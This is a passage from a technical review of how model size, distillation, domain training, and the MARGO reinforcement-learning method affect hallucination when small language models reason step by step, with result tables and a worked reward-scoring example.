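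However, students trained on the long chains used about 7 times as much computation on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice questions. At 7 times the usual computation, a 3B model uses about as much per question as a 21B model that answers briefly. The 14B student would therefore need less computation to run, although the 3B one fits in much less memory.

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the same study, compared student models on 18 benchmarks at equal compute. In most cases, a larger model trained on ordinary answers was the best choice or close to it. Training on long chains was competitive only on open-ended tasks at 7B and above, and even there, using long chains for 25% to 50% of the training data gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

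Both versions report only accuracy. Of the 12 benchmarks in the 2025 version, six were mathematical and two others supplied a passage containing the answer, so few of the questions could test whether long chains of thought make a student model invent facts.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the smallest student models do worse when trained on long chains of thought than on short ones, even in mathematics. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on two sets of solutions to 7,500 competition problems. A reasoning model wrote one set, with long chains that reflect on and revise earlier steps, and an ordinary model of the same size wrote the other, with shorter chains. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for eight of the students.

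| Student | Long chains (%) | Short chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |

Short chains worked better for every student model up to 3B, and long chains worked better for every student model from 7B up. The differences near the crossover could easily change, because one of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems but counts as much as the others. One more right answer on that benchmark raises the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference for Llama 3B.

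Mixing one long chain with every four short ones worked better than either kind alone. Qwen 3B reached 45.9% with the mixture. A 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long chains than the general 1.5B model. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow long chains.

Boizard and colleagues, by contrast, found that long chains began to help with mathematics at around 1.5B parameters. They used at least 40 times as many training examples as Li and colleagues, so the boundary between 3B and 7B in Li and colleagues' results may depend on the amount of training as well as the size of the student model. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy.

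### Retraining on one subject

Jung and Gonen tested whether training a model on medical or legal texts reduces false statements about those subjects. They asked specialized and general models about invented terms from each field.

| Field | General model, false answers (%) | Specialized model, false answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1 | MedGemma 4B: 47.2 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8 | BioMistral 7B: 76.0 |
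| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8 | SaulLM 7B: 89.7 |

MedGemma hallucinated about half as often as its general counterpart, while the other two specialized models hallucinated more than theirs. Training on a subject may make a model better at writing plausible definitions without making it better at recognizing terms that don't exist. The choice of training data may have prevented this in MedGemma, but the comparison does not show why it hallucinated less.

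### Penalizing a chain that spoils a right answer

The researchers who compared the Qwen3 models with thinking on and off also developed a training method, MARGO, to reduce the number of right answers that thinking makes wrong. It uses reinforcement learning and works as follows:

1. Take a TriviaQA question on which the model's accuracy with thinking differs clearly from its accuracy without it.
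2. Sample eight answers from the model, six with thinking and two without.
3. Have a judge model compare each answer with the reference. A right answer earns +1 and any other answer −1, with a bonus of 0.05 for correct formatting.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the parameters so that answers with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while keeping the model close to its original behavior.

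Ordinary training of this kind samples only answers with thinking, so it compares chains of thought only with each other. MARGO also compares them with the answer the model would give without thinking.

Suppose the question is which country administers Christmas Island, and the group has four answers. Three chains end in "United Kingdom", and the fourth answer, given directly, is "Australia", which is correct. Without the formatting bonus, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

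| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1: United Kingdom | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| Chain 2: United Kingdom | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| Chain 3: United Kingdom | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| Direct: Australia | +1 | +1.5 | +1.73 |

Training therefore makes all three chains less likely. If the fourth answer had been another chain ending in "United Kingdom", every reward would have equaled the average and every score would have been zero. The model would then have learned nothing from the question, even though it could answer it correctly without a chain.

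The opposite also holds. If the three chains were right and the direct answer wrong, the chains would score +0.58 each and the direct answer −1.73. In general, if α is the share of answers with thinking, a chain's expected score before the division is:

(its reward − average reward with thinking) + (1 − α) × (average reward with thinking − average reward without)

MARGO adds the second part. With six chains in a group of eight, α is 0.75, so each chain gains or loses a quarter of the difference between the two modes.

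### Results of MARGO

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and 8B on about 5,700 questions each. The next table shows the percentage of questions that three versions of each model answered correctly with thinking on: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning with thinking answers only, and one trained with MARGO.

| Benchmark | 4B, original | 4B, thinking only | 4B, MARGO | 8B, original | 8B, thinking only | 8B, MARGO |
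|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| TriviaQA | 46.1 | 47.4 | 49.1 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| NQ-Open | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| PopQA | 19.1 | 19.2 | 20.5 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| HotpotQA | 30.6 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Average | 22.8 | 23.3 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

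MARGO gave the best result on every benchmark, with average gains of 2.7 points for the 4B model and 2.0 for the 8B model. The original 8B model averaged 4.8 points higher than the original 4B model, so MARGO gave the 4B model a little over half the gain from doubling its size.

The researchers also tried training the models to choose when to think. Reinforcement learning gave averages of 22.9% and 27.6%, almost the same as always thinking. Training on examples of when to think and when to answer directly did worse, at 21.0% and 25.9%. Reinforcement learning on direct answers alone gave 21.1% and 26.7%.

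The largest gain was on SimpleQA Verified, where the 8B model gave about 44 more right answers on 1,000 questions. Those questions come from the full SimpleQA, yet the model gave only about 34 more right answers there. Random variation and corrected reference answers could explain the discrepancy, but it makes the apparent doubling on SimpleQA Verified less convincing than the steadier gains of 1 to 3 points on the other benchmarks.

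The choice of training questions mattered as much as the method. Training the 4B model with MARGO on randomly chosen TriviaQA questions left its average almost unchanged, at 22.9%. The two modes probably do about equally well on most random questions, so comparing them teaches the model little.

With MARGO, average scores on three sets of competition mathematics problems rose slightly, from 78.0% to 78.5% for the 4B model and from 79.2% to 80.7% for the 8B model. MARGO does not seem to work by shortening the chains of thought. On three of the factual benchmarks, the 4B model's replies became 3% to 5% shorter, while the 8B model's became up to 1.5% longer.

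For the 4B model, thinking turned fewer right answers into wrong ones on all three benchmarks where the researchers measured this. They wanted this effect, but because refusals again count as wrong, the results show higher accuracy but not necessarily less hallucination.

### What each remedy changes

The remedies differ in whether they add knowledge, improve the accuracy of each step or affect how the model uses a chain.

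| Remedy | Knowledge | Step accuracy | Use of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Stores more facts | Rises, most among the smallest models | Loses fewer right answers |
| Retrieval | Supplies facts in the prompt | Little direct effect | Can guide what to search for |
| Calculator or code interpreter | No change | Rises for calculations | Still needs a sound plan |
| Distillation | Adds few facts and may weaken recall | Rises on the kind of task in the training data | Often makes chains longer |
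| Routing | No change | No change | Decides whether to write one |
| MARGO | Not designed to add facts | Little change in mathematics | Favors chains that improve on a direct answer |

A larger store of facts would therefore do little for a small model that makes arithmetic mistakes, and distillation is a poor remedy for a model that lacks a fact, such as who won a tournament. When a model has stored the fact but fails to produce it after chain-of-thought reasoning, MARGO or routing addresses the problem more directly, though routing based on the question alone has not worked well on factual questions so far.

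Hallucination also depends on how often a model declines to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both recognized 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Yet Gemma hallucinated in 58.7% of cases and Llama in 30.0%, because Llama declined far more often. But a model that declines often is also less useful, and GPT-OSS 20B refused 55.9% of the questions.

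Longer thinking affects hallucination largely in the same way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined SimpleQA questions on which a model stopped hallucinating when it thought for longer. For a 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 88.8% of these improvements were refusals to answer rather than correct answers. Where longer thinking increased hallucination, most of the new false answers were to questions the model had previously declined.

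MARGO gives "I don't know" and a false answer the same reward, −1, so guessing never scores worse than declining and may score better. A reward of 0 for declining would discourage guesses that are probably wrong, much as the penalized SimpleQA score does.
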